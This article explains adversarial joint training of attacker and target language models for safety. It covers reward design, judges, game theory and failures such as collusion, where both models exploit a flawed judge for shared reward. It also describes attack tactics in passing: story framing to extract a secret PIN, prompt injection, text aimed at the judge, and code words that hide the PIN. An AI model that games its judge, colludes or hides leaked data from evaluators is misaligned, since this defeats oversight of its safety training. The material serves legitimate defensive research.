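# Collusion and co-adaptation between jointly trained attacker and target models

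## What joint training is and how it can fail

Joint training of an attacker and a target is a method for making AI models harder to trick. Developers use it mainly on language models, which power chatbots and AI agents. One model, the attacker, learns to write inputs that make the target model fail, while the target (many papers call it the defender) learns to resist them. A judge, which can be a short program or a third model, decides whether each attack succeeded, and this determines the rewards for both. The method automates red teaming, in which people attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before anyone hostile does.

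Developers hope that better attacks will train a better target, which will in turn force better attacks. But the two models interact only with each other and the judge, so they can reach high scores in ways that leave the target vulnerable to other attackers.

### The training loop

A harmless game shows the parts. The target is a chatbot whose instructions contain a four-digit PIN and an order never to reveal it. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used tasks of this kind, among many others, to train an attacker at OpenAI. One exchange runs as follows:

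1. The attacker writes a message, for instance a request for a bedtime story in which a bank clerk reads the PIN aloud.
2. The target answers.
3. The judge, here a few lines of code, searches the answer for the four digits. If it finds them, the attacker receives +1 and the target −1. If it doesn't, the signs swap.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the weights of both models in light of those rewards.

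The attack success rate is the share of attacks for which the judge records a failure of the target. Some papers instead compute it per goal, counting a goal as reached if any of several attempts works. The two figures can differ widely. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in sixteen independent attempts.

A target can avoid leaking the PIN by refusing every message, but then it is useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and developers guard against it by mixing ordinary requests into the game. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), half of the exchanges start from harmless requests, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious. In these exchanges, the attacker scores if the target refuses.

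Step 4 is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts without being shown a correct answer, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In a common version, each attempt's weight in the update is (r − m) / s, where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If all sixteen attempts in a group receive the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

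A model trained for long enough to maximize reward can drift into odd text that the judge happens to score highly. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. For each word, the algorithm subtracts β · log(p / q) from the reward, where p is the trained model's probability for that word, q is the reference model's, and β sets the penalty's strength. If a word has become ten times more likely, the penalty is about 2.3β.

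### Why developers train both sides

When the target is frozen, only the attacker learns, so training produces an attack tool but doesn't make the target safer. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) uses this setup as a warm-up, then alternates between the two models, training one for a fixed number of steps while the other is frozen. The paper compares the coupling between the models to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes.

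*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one round of alternating training. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, the target answers, a classifier judges the answers, and the attacker learns from the verdicts. The attacker then repeats this with fresh attacks. The target trains next, but only if the round produced at least four successful attacks. It trains on pairs that teach it to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave. *MAGIC* (2026) alternates training so that the target can move towards its best response, the strategy that scores highest against a given fixed opponent.

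With simultaneous updates, neither role has to wait while the other trains. Liu and colleagues have a single model play both attacker and target and learn from both sets of rewards at once. This is self-play in the strict sense, where a model trains against copies or versions of itself, though some papers use the term for any attacker-target training.

The argument for training both sides is that either one soon stops being useful if it is frozen. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by freezing each side in turn. The target is an AI agent that uses tools, and the attacks are indirect prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the e-mails or web pages that the agent reads. The attacker improves by searching over attacks rather than by changing a model's weights, so the setup is close to joint training but not identical. Against a fixed set of attacks, the attack success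 rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and then to zero, so the agent had little left to learn in later rounds. Against a frozen agent, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. When both sides adapted, it fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds.

The agent trained on fixed attacks looked better in training, where its final attack success rate was zero, compared with 3.2% for the agent trained on moving attacks. But in the final evaluation, attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the agent trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% of the time against the other.

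Fixed attacks become less useful over time because a target can learn their surface features. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 attacks from a standard benchmark by hand. They kept each attack's goal and place of insertion and changed only the delivery, so that the harmful step looked like part of the task. Success rates against three existing defences rose from 6.2% to 20.8%, from 8.3% to 54.2% and from 14.6% to 33.3%.

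Training against a frozen target does similar damage to the attacker. In *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, a talk on the work with Liu and colleagues, Jaques (2025) argues that red-teaming a static model keeps turning up the same few exploits, whereas a target that patches each exploit removes the attacker's reason to repeat it. Liu and colleagues' measurements support this. When they sorted attacks into 35 tactics, an attacker trained against a fixed target used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in joint training.

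On the target's side, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on static attacks until it was almost perfectly harmless in training. It still failed on 51.4% of the disguised harmful requests in a test collection, compared with 27.2% for the jointly trained version and 74.2% for the original model. The two trained versions tied at 0.5% on one benchmark of undisguised requests, so the advantage of joint training was in handling disguise. These comparisons come from the people who built the joint methods, and a 27.2% failure rate is far from robust. Still, the evidence so far that a frozen partner becomes less useful for training looks fairly solid, because it comes from different kinds of attack and different training algorithms.

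### What game theory promises

The PIN game as first described is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always exactly the other's loss. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Liu and colleagues prove that at such an equilibrium the target answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts the attacker never sends.

Suppose the judge scores each exchange from −1 to 1, the target tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a bare refusal always scores 0. At equilibrium, the target cannot raise its average score by always refusing, so that average is at least 0. The attacker cannot lower the average by always sending the same prompt, so the target's expected score on every prompt is at least that average, and therefore at least 0.

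Each premise can fail in practice. "Safe" means safe according to the judge, and a program that looks for digits will miss a PIN spelled out in words. Real training also adds rewards and penalties that aren't zero-sum. Liu and colleagues reward each role for keeping to a required format and apply a KL penalty, and neither is offset in the opponent's score. Training may also never reach the equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues concede. According to *DACE* (2026), the attacker tends instead to fall back on a few high-scoring kinds of attack, while the target forgets how to resist earlier ones.

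Exploitability measures how far a given target is from the ideal. It is the amount that a best-response attacker, trained from scratch, gains against the target while the target stays fixed.

### Collusion and co-adaptation

Collusion is a stable pattern in which both models earn reward while the training fails to achieve its purpose. Suppose the developer of the PIN game adds two small bonuses, one for attacks that the judge rates as realistic and one for answers that it rates as careful. Suppose also that the judge overrates a formulaic exchange, a stern demand followed by a stern refusal. Both models can then earn steady reward by repeating it. As long as real attacks succeed too rarely to earn more, the reward does not push either model to change, and the target learns nothing about bedtime stories.

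Strictly opposed rewards should prevent this kind of shared gain, and *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) gives that as a reason for using them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead lets the two reward functions differ, so the game is zero-sum only if one is the exact negative of the other.

Co-adaptation means that each model fits the habits of its training partner, so its skill does not carry over to other models. For example, a target trained only against attacks framed as stories may learn to refuse stories. This can happen even with a flawless judge and perfectly opposed rewards, so fixing the rewards does not prevent it. The direct way to check for it is cross-play, which means testing models against partners or opponents they did not train with.

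Neither pattern requires intent. The update rule makes whatever earned reward more probable, so if an exchange rewards both models, both become more likely to repeat it, without any plan or representation of a deal. Blair and Pollack used the word "collusion" in the 1990s, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, for programs that learn games by playing each other. They said that they were anthropomorphising competing influences inside a learning process. Their examples include players that draw every game and players that take turns giving each other easy wins.

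| Failure | How it could look in the PIN game | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shared gain from judge errors | Both models repeat a stock exchange that the judge overrates | Both rewards rise together; people reading the transcripts disagree with the judge |
| Private codes | An odd opening phrase changes how the target behaves | Rewording the phrase changes the outcome; other targets ignore it |
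| Cycling | The target learns to resist stories, then riddles, and by then gives way to stories again | Success rates swing up and down; old attacks work again |
| Attacker narrowing | Every message asks for a bedtime story | Attacks look alike whatever request they started from |
| Target disables only its training attacker | The target refuses all stories but gives the PIN to a stranger who asks in French | Few successes in training, many for a newly trained attacker |
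| Disengagement | No message ever obtains the PIN, or every message does | Success rate stuck near 0% or 100%; rewards in a group are all equal |

Attacker narrowing is also called mode collapse, the general term for a generative model producing only a few of the many kinds of output it should cover. *DACE* measures it by sorting the attacks into kinds, computing the entropy of their distribution, and dividing by the maximum possible entropy. The result is 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over all kinds and 0 when they all fall into one. *DACE* defines collapse as a value below a chosen threshold.

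Disengagement follows from the update formula. When one side always wins, all rewards in a group are equal and every weight in the update is zero. The alternating scheme requires at least four successful attacks to train the target, so a target that is far stronger than the attacker receives no further training.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these failures were named in research on coevolution, long before anyone trained a chatbot this way. Coevolution is a branch of evolutionary computing in which a program breeds candidate solutions by mutation and selection and scores them against other evolving candidates. Around 1990, Daniel Hillis bred sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, against a second population of lists that scored points when the networks failed to sort them. His good results attracted many imitators, who soon ran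 into problems.

Pollack and Blair (1998) describe a surprising success in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. Their backgammon program played against a slightly mutated copy of itself and shifted its weights whenever the copy won. Such a crude method should have stalled. They credited its success to the game itself, which they said prevented bad equilibria in the "meta-game" of learning. Blair and Pollack later pointed to the dice, which push play into unfamiliar positions, and to the absence of draws.

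Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack set out the standard list of pathologies in 2001. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), which builds on their work, repeats their account of when each is more likely. Cycling is more likely in games with a rock-paper-scissors structure, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Overspecialisation, or focusing, tends to appear when the task has several dimensions and a player can win by mastering one. Disengagement is more likely when the game favours one side. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, applied the list to computer attacks and defences and included forgetting, in which a player loses the ability to beat an opponent it used to beat.

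A toy game from the 2001 work illustrates disengagement. Each player is a string of bits, and the string with more ones wins. In a later experiment with strings of 100 bits, random mutation favoured one population over the other. Both climbed to about 50 ones by generation 150. Then every member of the favoured population began to beat every opponent. Win rates no longer differed within either population, so selection had no effect, and mutation alone moved the favoured population to about 75 ones and the other to about 25. Without the bias, the populations came close to 100 ones. *Substitution of the Fittest* measures disengagement as the gap between the two populations' average win rates, which reaches 1 when one side wins every game.

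The list transfers to language models as a set of failures to look for, but their frequency may differ, because coevolution works on whole populations through mutation, while joint training usually adjusts one or two very large models in small steps. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter on the field, points out that without an explicit yardstick it is hard even to judge whether a coevolutionary algorithm is making progress. The same difficulty applies to joint training, where an attack success rate measured against the current training partner falls both when the target improves and when the attacker gets worse.

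## Setting the rewards and the judge

Joint training changes the two models only through their rewards, so the designer has to decide what to reward each model for and which judge assigns the rewards. A badly chosen reward can encourage the attacker to make weak attacks or the target to refuse every request.

### The meta-game of learning

Pollack and Blair modelled this decision as a game, which they called the meta-game of learning. A teacher asks a student a series of questions, the student responds, and each receives a payoff. The teacher tries to expose the student's weaknesses, while the student tries to avoid correction. The student will eventually be tested in an environment outside the game, and the designer has to find payoffs under which the student keeps improving by that outside measure. In joint training, the attacker is the teacher, the target is the student, and the outside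 measure is how well the target resists the attackers it will meet after release.

They argue that neither obvious way to reward the teacher is satisfactory. If the teacher's reward rises with the student's, the teacher does best by asking easy questions. If it falls as the student's rises, the teacher may ask questions that are too hard for the student to learn from.

Backgammon experiments provided some evidence on how an opponent's strength affects learning. In one experiment, a program learned by playing against a fixed opponent from an earlier run. Against a weak opponent, it learned quickly at first, then slowed down as it began to win most games. Against a strong opponent, it learned very slowly at first, then sped up as its chances of winning approached 50%. A version that played against its own current champion, which was always about as good as it was, outperformed all the versions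 with fixed opponents, averaged over four runs.

Evenly matched players can fail in a different way, by settling into a pattern that lets both avoid correction. Pollack and Blair call such patterns mediocre stable states and point out that they are Nash equilibria of the meta-game. In their example, a student answers every question correctly and gives the teacher good evaluations for not asking harder ones.

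Blair and Pollack describe the mechanism as a feedback loop. Suppose the positions in a game fall into two regions, X and Y. If player A steers play into X, its opponent B gets better at X, which makes X less advantageous for A, so the loop corrects itself. But if B can also steer, it has a reason to choose X once it is good at it. A then specialises in X as well, and the two may end up playing nothing else. Blair and Pollack did not measure the strength of either loop. When an attack is a single message, only the attacker chooses the subject, so the correcting loop should be stronger. For example, a target that gets good at resisting bedtime stories makes them a poor choice of attack, but a judge that rewards both sides for bedtime stories weakens that correction.

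Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, applied the same reasoning to tutoring software that learns from its students. They considered several plausible rewards for the tutor and found a bad equilibrium for each:

- A tutor that earns reward for broad coverage exposes students to more than they can absorb.
- Reward for correct answers keeps it on familiar material.
- Reward for wrong answers leads it to questions far beyond the student.
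- Reward for the student's attention or ratings turns it into an entertainer.

These were predictions rather than results, but each has a counterpart in red teaming. An attacker can earn reward for variety, the target's success, the target's failure or a high score from the judge, and none of these is safe to maximise alone.

### How a shared bonus creates a second equilibrium

A small example shows what opposed rewards prevent. The attacker can either probe the target seriously or send an attack that has no real chance of working, and the target can be either robust or lazy. The table gives the attacker's payoffs, and the target receives the negative of each.

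| | Robust target | Lazy target |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Token attack | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The attacker gets a higher reward from probing, whatever the target does. Against a probing attacker, the target loses 0.1 if it is robust and 0.4 if it is lazy, so being robust is better. The only equilibrium is therefore for the attacker to probe and the target to be robust. Because the game is zero-sum, no other outcome could give both models a higher reward.

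Now suppose the judge overrates exchanges that pair a token attack with a lazy target, so that both models receive 0.7 for them. This table lists the attacker's payoff first.

| | Robust target | Lazy target |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.1, −0.1 | 0.4, −0.4 |
| Token attack | −0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.7 |

Against a lazy target, the attacker now gets a reward of 0.7 for a token attack and 0.4 for probing. Against token attacks, the target gets 0.7 for being lazy and 0.2 for being robust. Neither model gains by changing its strategy alone, so token attacks and a lazy target form a second equilibrium, where both models get much higher rewards than when the attacker probes and the target is robust.

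The original equilibrium still exists, so the outcome depends on where training starts. Token attacks earn more reward than probing when the target is lazy more than half the time, so if the target is mostly lazy at the start of training, the attacker already has an incentive to stop probing. Laziness earns the target more reward than robustness when more than 37.5% of attacks are token attacks. At exactly 50% laziness and 37.5% token attacks, there is a third equilibrium in which both models mix their strategies, but a small push in either direction ends it.

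Collusion also depends on the size of the shared reward. If the judge gave both models 0.3 instead of 0.7, the attacker could get more by probing the lazy target, which would give it 0.4, and the collusion would end. So a shared reward sustains collusion only if it exceeds what the attacker could get by exploiting the target's laziness. This condition is easy to meet early in training, when the attacker may be too weak to exploit even a lazy target.

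Not every departure from zero-sum rewards has this effect. Collusion needs a reward that depends on the combination of attack and answer, and most of what a judge scores does depend on it. The format reward in Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) goes to the attacker whatever the target does, so it cannot reward the two models for matching each other's behaviour. A badly chosen format reward could still distort training. In the first table, an extra reward of more than 0.3 for every token attack would stop the attacker from probing a robust target.

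### What the safety theorem leaves open

Opposed rewards also underlie Liu and colleagues' theorem that the target is safe on every prompt at a Nash equilibrium. They assume that a bare refusal scores 0, an unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer scores at least 0.

Their proof also assumes that the target gives a fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. In that case, the proof guarantees only that the target's *average* score on each prompt is at least 0. This still rules out unsafe replies to a plainly harmful request, where no safe answer can score above 0, because even one unsafe reply in a thousand would pull the average below 0. But if a safe and helpful answer to a prompt scores 0.5, the target could answer unsafely one time in three and still average 0.

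Even where the guarantee holds, it does not make the target useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that a target that refuses everything can also be part of an equilibrium. Such a target scores 0 on every prompt, so the attacker cannot gain by sending different ones. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer scores higher than a refusal, the target cannot gain by answering.

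At the other extreme, they describe an "oracle", a target that gives the best possible safe answer to every prompt. The attacker's best response to the oracle is again to send only prompts for which no answer is better than a refusal, so both pairs earn the same rewards. The useless target and the oracle differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

This result applies to an attacker that has already settled on harmful prompts. La Malfa and colleagues also prove a bound that covers attackers close to that one. If two attackers' prompt distributions differ by δ in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), any given target's average payoff against them differs by at most 2δ. An attacker that mixes in a few harmless prompts therefore gives the target only a weak reason to stop refusing.

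For example, suppose a share *h* of the prompts are harmless. A good answer to a harmless prompt earns 1, and answering a harmful prompt earns −1. The target recognises every harmless prompt but also mistakes a fraction *e* of the harmful ones for harmless. If it answers everything that looks harmless, it earns an average of *h* − (1 − *h*)*e*, compared with 0 for refusing everything. When 5% of prompts are harmless, answering earns more than refusing only if *e* is below about 5%. When half are harmless, answering earns more at any error rate below 100%.

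That is a good reason to mix harmless prompts into the game, as Liu and colleagues do. The rewards they implemented also differ from those in the theorem. The target gets one reward for giving a harmless answer and another for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. If each reward is +1 or −1, the target earns 2 for refusing a harmful prompt or helping with a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless one, and −2 for complying with a harmful one. A target that refuses everything averages 1 on an even mix, half the maximum.

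How well this works seems to depend on the starting model. Liu and colleagues trained a variant that answered without private reasoning. When trained from Llama 3.1 8B, this variant complied with only 45% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 83% for the version that reasoned first. When trained from three Qwen 2.5 models, it complied with 92% to 96%. La Malfa and colleagues tested Qwen models trained with Self-RedTeam and measured at least 99% compliance on such requests. A target that always refuses is possible in theory, and one Llama variant moved some way towards it, but training does not usually end there when the game includes harmless requests.

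### Paying the attacker for the right failure

Opposed rewards cause a different problem when the target's reward also depends on the quality of its answers. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* introduces AdvGame, in which the target should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones, which means offering safe information on a related subject instead of just refusing.

If the attacker's reward is the opposite of the target's, the attacker is rewarded whenever the target deflects a harmful request badly or complies badly with a harmless one. Gibberish is a bad response in both cases. The paper argues that the attacker would therefore learn to confuse the target into producing nonsense, rather than trick it into giving harmful help.

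AdvGame instead swaps the two criteria. The attacker does well if the target complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The table simplifies this to a yes or no, but the judge compares pairs.

| Original request | Target's answer | Attacker gains if its reward is the reverse of the target's | Attacker gains with swapped criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful help | Yes | Yes |
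| Harmful | Safe related information | No | No |
| Harmful | Gibberish | Yes | No |
| Harmless | Useful help | No | No |
| Harmless | Evasion | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless | Gibberish | Yes | No |

With swapped criteria the game is no longer zero-sum, since gibberish is bad for both models, and this removes some of the protection against shared gain. An answer that opens with safe general advice and then includes the requested details might look like good deflection when the judge assesses the target and like good compliance when it assesses the attacker, so both models would be rewarded because the judge is inconsistent. This risk is hypothetical, but strictly opposed rewards would exclude it.

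The case for swapping rests mainly on the argument about gibberish. AdvGame beats Self-RedTeam on most of the paper's safety benchmarks, but the two methods also differ in their judges and in whether the attacker and target share weights, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the swap.

### Regret as a reward

Provoking gibberish is an example of a more general problem: an adversary rewarded only for the learner's failure will look for impossible tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) address this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, where one model designs mazes and another learns to solve them. If the designer is rewarded with the negative of the learner's score, it can wall off the goal. The learner then fails whatever it does and learns nothing.

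Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner and rewards the designer with the second learner's score minus the first's. This difference estimates regret, which is how much better the first learner could have done in the same maze. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect.

| Maze | First learner's score | Second learner's score | Pure adversary's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
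| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open room | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

A pure adversary would build the maze with the walled-off goal, while a designer rewarded for regret would build the hard but solvable one. As the first learner catches up on that maze, the regret shrinks, and the designer has to find another that only the second learner can solve.

PAIRED deliberately makes the designer and the second learner allies by rewarding both for higher regret. This alliance is useful because they can earn the reward only from mazes that the second learner can solve, and the first learner can remove it by learning to solve them too. At a Nash equilibrium, the first learner minimises its worst-case regret. In practice, the regret estimate is only as good as the second learner. If both learners fail at a solvable maze, the measured regret is 0 and the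 designer gets no reward for building it.

A red-teaming version could reward the attacker for prompts that the target handles badly and a second target handles well. An attack that reduced every model to gibberish would then earn no reward. A second target may add little for plainly harmful requests, since a refusal is always acceptable. It would help more with harmless requests that look suspicious, because it is unclear whether any model could have recognised those as harmless. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame check whether the attack is fair instead of using regret.

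### Checking that attacks are valid

An attacker can win unfairly by changing whether a request is harmful. If its task is to make a harmless request look suspicious, it can write one that is actually harmful, and the mix of harmless and harmful requests then no longer works as intended. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a faithfulness reward. The attacker gains a fixed amount if a classifier gives the rewritten request the same label as the original, harmful or harmless, and loses that amount otherwise.

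The reward was not always enough to keep the attacker's rewrites faithful. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen target, the share of faithful rewrites fell to about 50%. Half of the original requests were harmless, so an attacker could reach that figure while ignoring its assigned category.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1, ignoring the format reward. Given a harmless request, a faithful attacker earns +1 if the target refuses and −1 if it helps. If the attacker writes a harmful request instead and the target complies, the attacker earns 2 from the game and loses 1 for unfaithfulness, for a total of +1. When the target rarely refuses, a faithful attacker will usually earn −1 and an unfaithful one +1, so a penalty of this size is too small to make faithfulness the better choice.

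AdvGame uses a rule that the attacker cannot buy its way out of:

1. The attacker writes two versions of a request.
2. A faithfulness judge decides whether each version keeps the original intent.
3. The target answers each faithful version twice. Another judge picks the better answer in each pair, and the target learns from that choice.
4. If both versions are faithful, a judge looks at the target's better answer to each and uses the swapped criteria to pick the winning attack. If only one version is faithful, it wins automatically. If neither is, training skips the request.

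The target never trains on unfaithful attacks, and an unfaithful attack can never beat a faithful one, however much damage it would have done. The comparison in step 4 also keeps attacks from being rewarded for luck. If the target gives one bad answer and one good one, the attack gets credit only for what it achieved in the good one.

When a judge gives scores rather than comparisons, the natural equivalent is to give invalid attacks a reward of zero, but an invalid attack should never earn more than a valid attack that fails. In the PIN game, a failed attack earns −1, so zero would be an improvement. If fifteen valid attacks fail in a group of sixteen and the other attack is invalid, the mean reward is about −0.94 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the invalid attack gets a weight of about +3.9 in the update. The attacker would learn to write more invalid attacks just when the target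 had become hard to beat.

### What the judge reads

Even a valid attack can contain text meant for the judge, such as a sentence telling any evaluator to classify the answer as harmful. AdvGame therefore hides the attack from the judges that compare answers, which read only the original request and the target's answers. In Self-RedTeam, however, the classifier has to read the attack because one of its tasks is to decide whether the attack is harmful.

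Hiding the attack from the judge removes the attacker's most direct way to influence it, but other ways remain. AdvGame's faithfulness judge still has to read the attack to compare it with the original request. The attacker can also prompt the target to repeat a phrase, which then reaches the other judges in the target's answer.

A judge that does not see the attack also loses some context. If an attack in the PIN game sets up a code in which each fruit stands for a digit, a list of four fruits reveals the PIN but looks innocent to that judge.

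Where a simple program can recognise a failure with certainty, it makes sense to let it override a model judge, because persuasive text can't stop a search for four digits from finding them. The override should work in only one direction. If the digits appear, the attack has succeeded, but if they don't, the model judge still has to check whether they were disguised, as fruit for example.

### Comparisons or scores

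A judge that scores each answer separately needs a consistent scale. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* cites earlier evidence that language models are bad at keeping one and better at choosing between two answers. AdvGame therefore uses comparisons throughout.

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, relates a judge's preferences to rewards. The probability that answer *y* beats answer *y′* is 1 / (1 + exp(*R*(*y′*) − *R*(*y*))), where *R* is the underlying quality of an answer. An answer whose *R* is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Only the difference in *R* matters, so an error that raises both answers equally cancels out. For example, if a judge overrates stern refusals, neither answer benefits when both are stern refusals, but the bias remains when only one is.

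Of AdvGame's choices about rewards and judging, this is the one that the main ablations isolate. (An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to see how much it matters.) Replacing the comparisons with separate scores, while leaving the rest of the method alone, made the Qwen target much easier to attack:

| Test | Attack success rate with comparisons | Attack success rate with separate scores |
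|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, with ready-made attacks | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful requests | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| "Do Anything Now" prompts | 10.3% | 20.7% |

The target's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, also fell from 61.3 to 56.3. GPT-4o, which was not the training judge, judged harmfulness in the safety tests, so the advantage is unlikely to come only from a good fit to the training judge. The result still covers only one model and one training method.

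Another variant used separate scores and a different learning algorithm. On Llama, ready-made HarmBench attacks succeeded against it only 1.7% of the time, but it complied with only 45.6% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 69.9% for the version with comparisons. Because the algorithm changed too, we cannot tell how much the scores contributed to these results.

The other safeguards have less direct support. AdvGame's main ablations also vary the training objective, freeze the attacker and remove the averaging of weights over time, but they do not test the hidden attack text, the faithfulness rule or the swapped criteria. The baselines that Liu and colleagues list for Self-RedTeam leave out one of the two roles, the private reasoning or some additional supervised training, but none leaves out the faithfulness reward or the harmless requests. There are good arguments for all of these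 measures, and the frozen-target experiment shows that unfaithful attacks are a real problem, but neither set of comparisons shows how much each measure contributes.

### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge makes the same mistakes throughout training, which gives the attacker and target time to find them. An obvious response is to train the judge too. TriPlay-RL (2026) trains an evaluator as a third role, which La Malfa and colleagues describe as a way to stabilise training. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), a safety judge and a target train together as collaborators.

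Training the judge alongside the attacker and target adds a third player to the meta-game, whose reward matters as much as the others'. Rewarding the judge for agreeing with labels from outside the loop, such as human verdicts, encourages it to keep up with new kinds of attack. But if it learns from labels that the attacker or target helped to produce, all three models can settle on the same mistake. The attack success rate would not reveal this, because it is calculated from the judge's verdicts.

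Zero-sum rewards would not solve the problem either, because they rule out shared gain only when there are two players. With three, two can gain together at the expense of the third. PAIRED uses such an alliance on purpose, but an alliance between the target and its judge would defeat the training.

A developer who trains the judge can keep a frozen copy from before training and a set of exchanges labelled by people, and compare the trained judge with both during the run. Growing disagreement with the frozen copy may mean that the judge has improved or that it has drifted, and only the human labels can show which. The labelled set also has to include recent attacks, since a judge can remain accurate on old exchanges while it learns to miss new attacks.

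## Deciding whether attacker and target share weights

After choosing the rewards, the designer has to decide which weights each reward will update. If one model plays both roles, both rewards update the same weights, so learning to write better attacks may also change how the model answers them. Separate weights avoid this, but they usually need more memory.

### Three designs

In Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues use a single model as both attacker and target, with an instruction setting its role. They normalise rewards separately for each role before the update and found this step critical for learning from the two roles' opposing rewards.

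The PIN game shows why normalising each role's rewards separately matters. Suppose the target wins 12 of 16 exchanges. If the algorithm pooled the rewards of both roles, the 12 failed attacks would each get a weight of −1 and the four successful ones +1, so on balance the model would learn to avoid whatever it writes as an attacker. With separate normalisation, the failed attacks get about −0.58 each and the successful ones +1.73, so the attacker's weights sum to zero.

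*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (AdvGame) and *MAGIC* each train separate attacker and target models. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so both methods had to work around this. For its Llama experiments, AdvGame starts the attacker from an "abliterated" version of the model, which no longer has its safety guardrails. *MAGIC* first trains its attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, such as role-play and persuasion, with reasoning written by a Gemini model.

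La Malfa and colleagues propose a compromise called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the original model and train a small LoRA adapter for each role. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix *W*, and only the thin matrices are trained. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter has only 131,072. Their largest setup adds about 250 million weights to a 14-billion-parameter model, or 1.8%.

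### The self-consistency argument

La Malfa and colleagues argue that a model playing both roles puts too little pressure on itself. Let *r* be the target's reward for an exchange, so that the attacker's reward is −*r*. Let ∇log π(text) be the gradient of a text's log-probability, meaning the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more probable as fast as possible. When both roles learn at once, the shared weights move in this direction, averaged over many exchanges:

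*r* · [∇log π(answer | attack) − ∇log π(attack)]

The first term trains the target and the second trains the attacker. The effect depends on the sign of *r*:

- **The target resists, so *r* is positive.** The answer becomes more probable and the attack less so. According to La Malfa and colleagues, the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles, which isn't the same as finding stronger ones.
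- **The attack succeeds, so *r* is negative.** The attack becomes more probable and the answer less so. The same weights have to preserve the attack and remove the weakness that it exploited.

They conclude that the two forces collide and leave the model mediocre in both roles. *MAGIC* goes further and calls such conflicts inevitable.

La Malfa and colleagues express the coupling between attacker and target as the inner product of their gradients. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction, negative when they oppose each other and zero when they are at right angles. If the two roles share weights, a small step of size η that trains only the target changes the attacker's expected reward by about η times this inner product. With separate adapters, a step for the target doesn't change the attacker's weights, and the attacker influences the target only through its prompts.

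### Testing the argument

Because the game is zero-sum, if we differentiate both roles' expected rewards with respect to all the shared weights, the two gradients are equal and opposite. The combined update is then always zero, and the inner product can never be positive.

The update above avoids this only because each role's gradient counts only that role's own outputs and treats the other role's as fixed. Self-RedTeam trains this way. If a developer differentiated the whole exchange by mistake, the opposed rewards would cancel and the model would train only on whatever bonuses remained, including any that both roles share.

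Call these partial gradients *g*<sub>A</sub> for the attacker and *g*<sub>T</sub> for the target. A step that trains only the target then changes the attacker's expected reward by about

η · (*g*<sub>A</sub>·*g*<sub>T</sub> − |*g*<sub>T</sub>|²).

The second term is the target getting better, and it would be there with separate weights too. Only the inner product comes from sharing weights.

When both roles take a step at the same learning rate, sharing weights adds this inner product to each role's improvement, measured against its partner from before the step. The table shows an invented example, in units of η, in which |*g*<sub>T</sub>|² is 4 and |*g*<sub>A</sub>|² is 1.

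| Weights | Target's improvement | Attacker's improvement | Change in the score between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4 | 1 | 3 in the target's favour |
| Shared, inner product −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 in the target's favour |
| Shared, inner product +1 | 5 | 2 | 3 in the target's favour |

In the second row, the attacker has stopped improving, but the score between the two roles moves exactly as it does with separate weights. So interference can weaken both roles without showing up in the reward curves, at least for small, plain gradient steps. To detect it, a developer who shares weights would have to log the inner product or test each role against a saved copy of the other.

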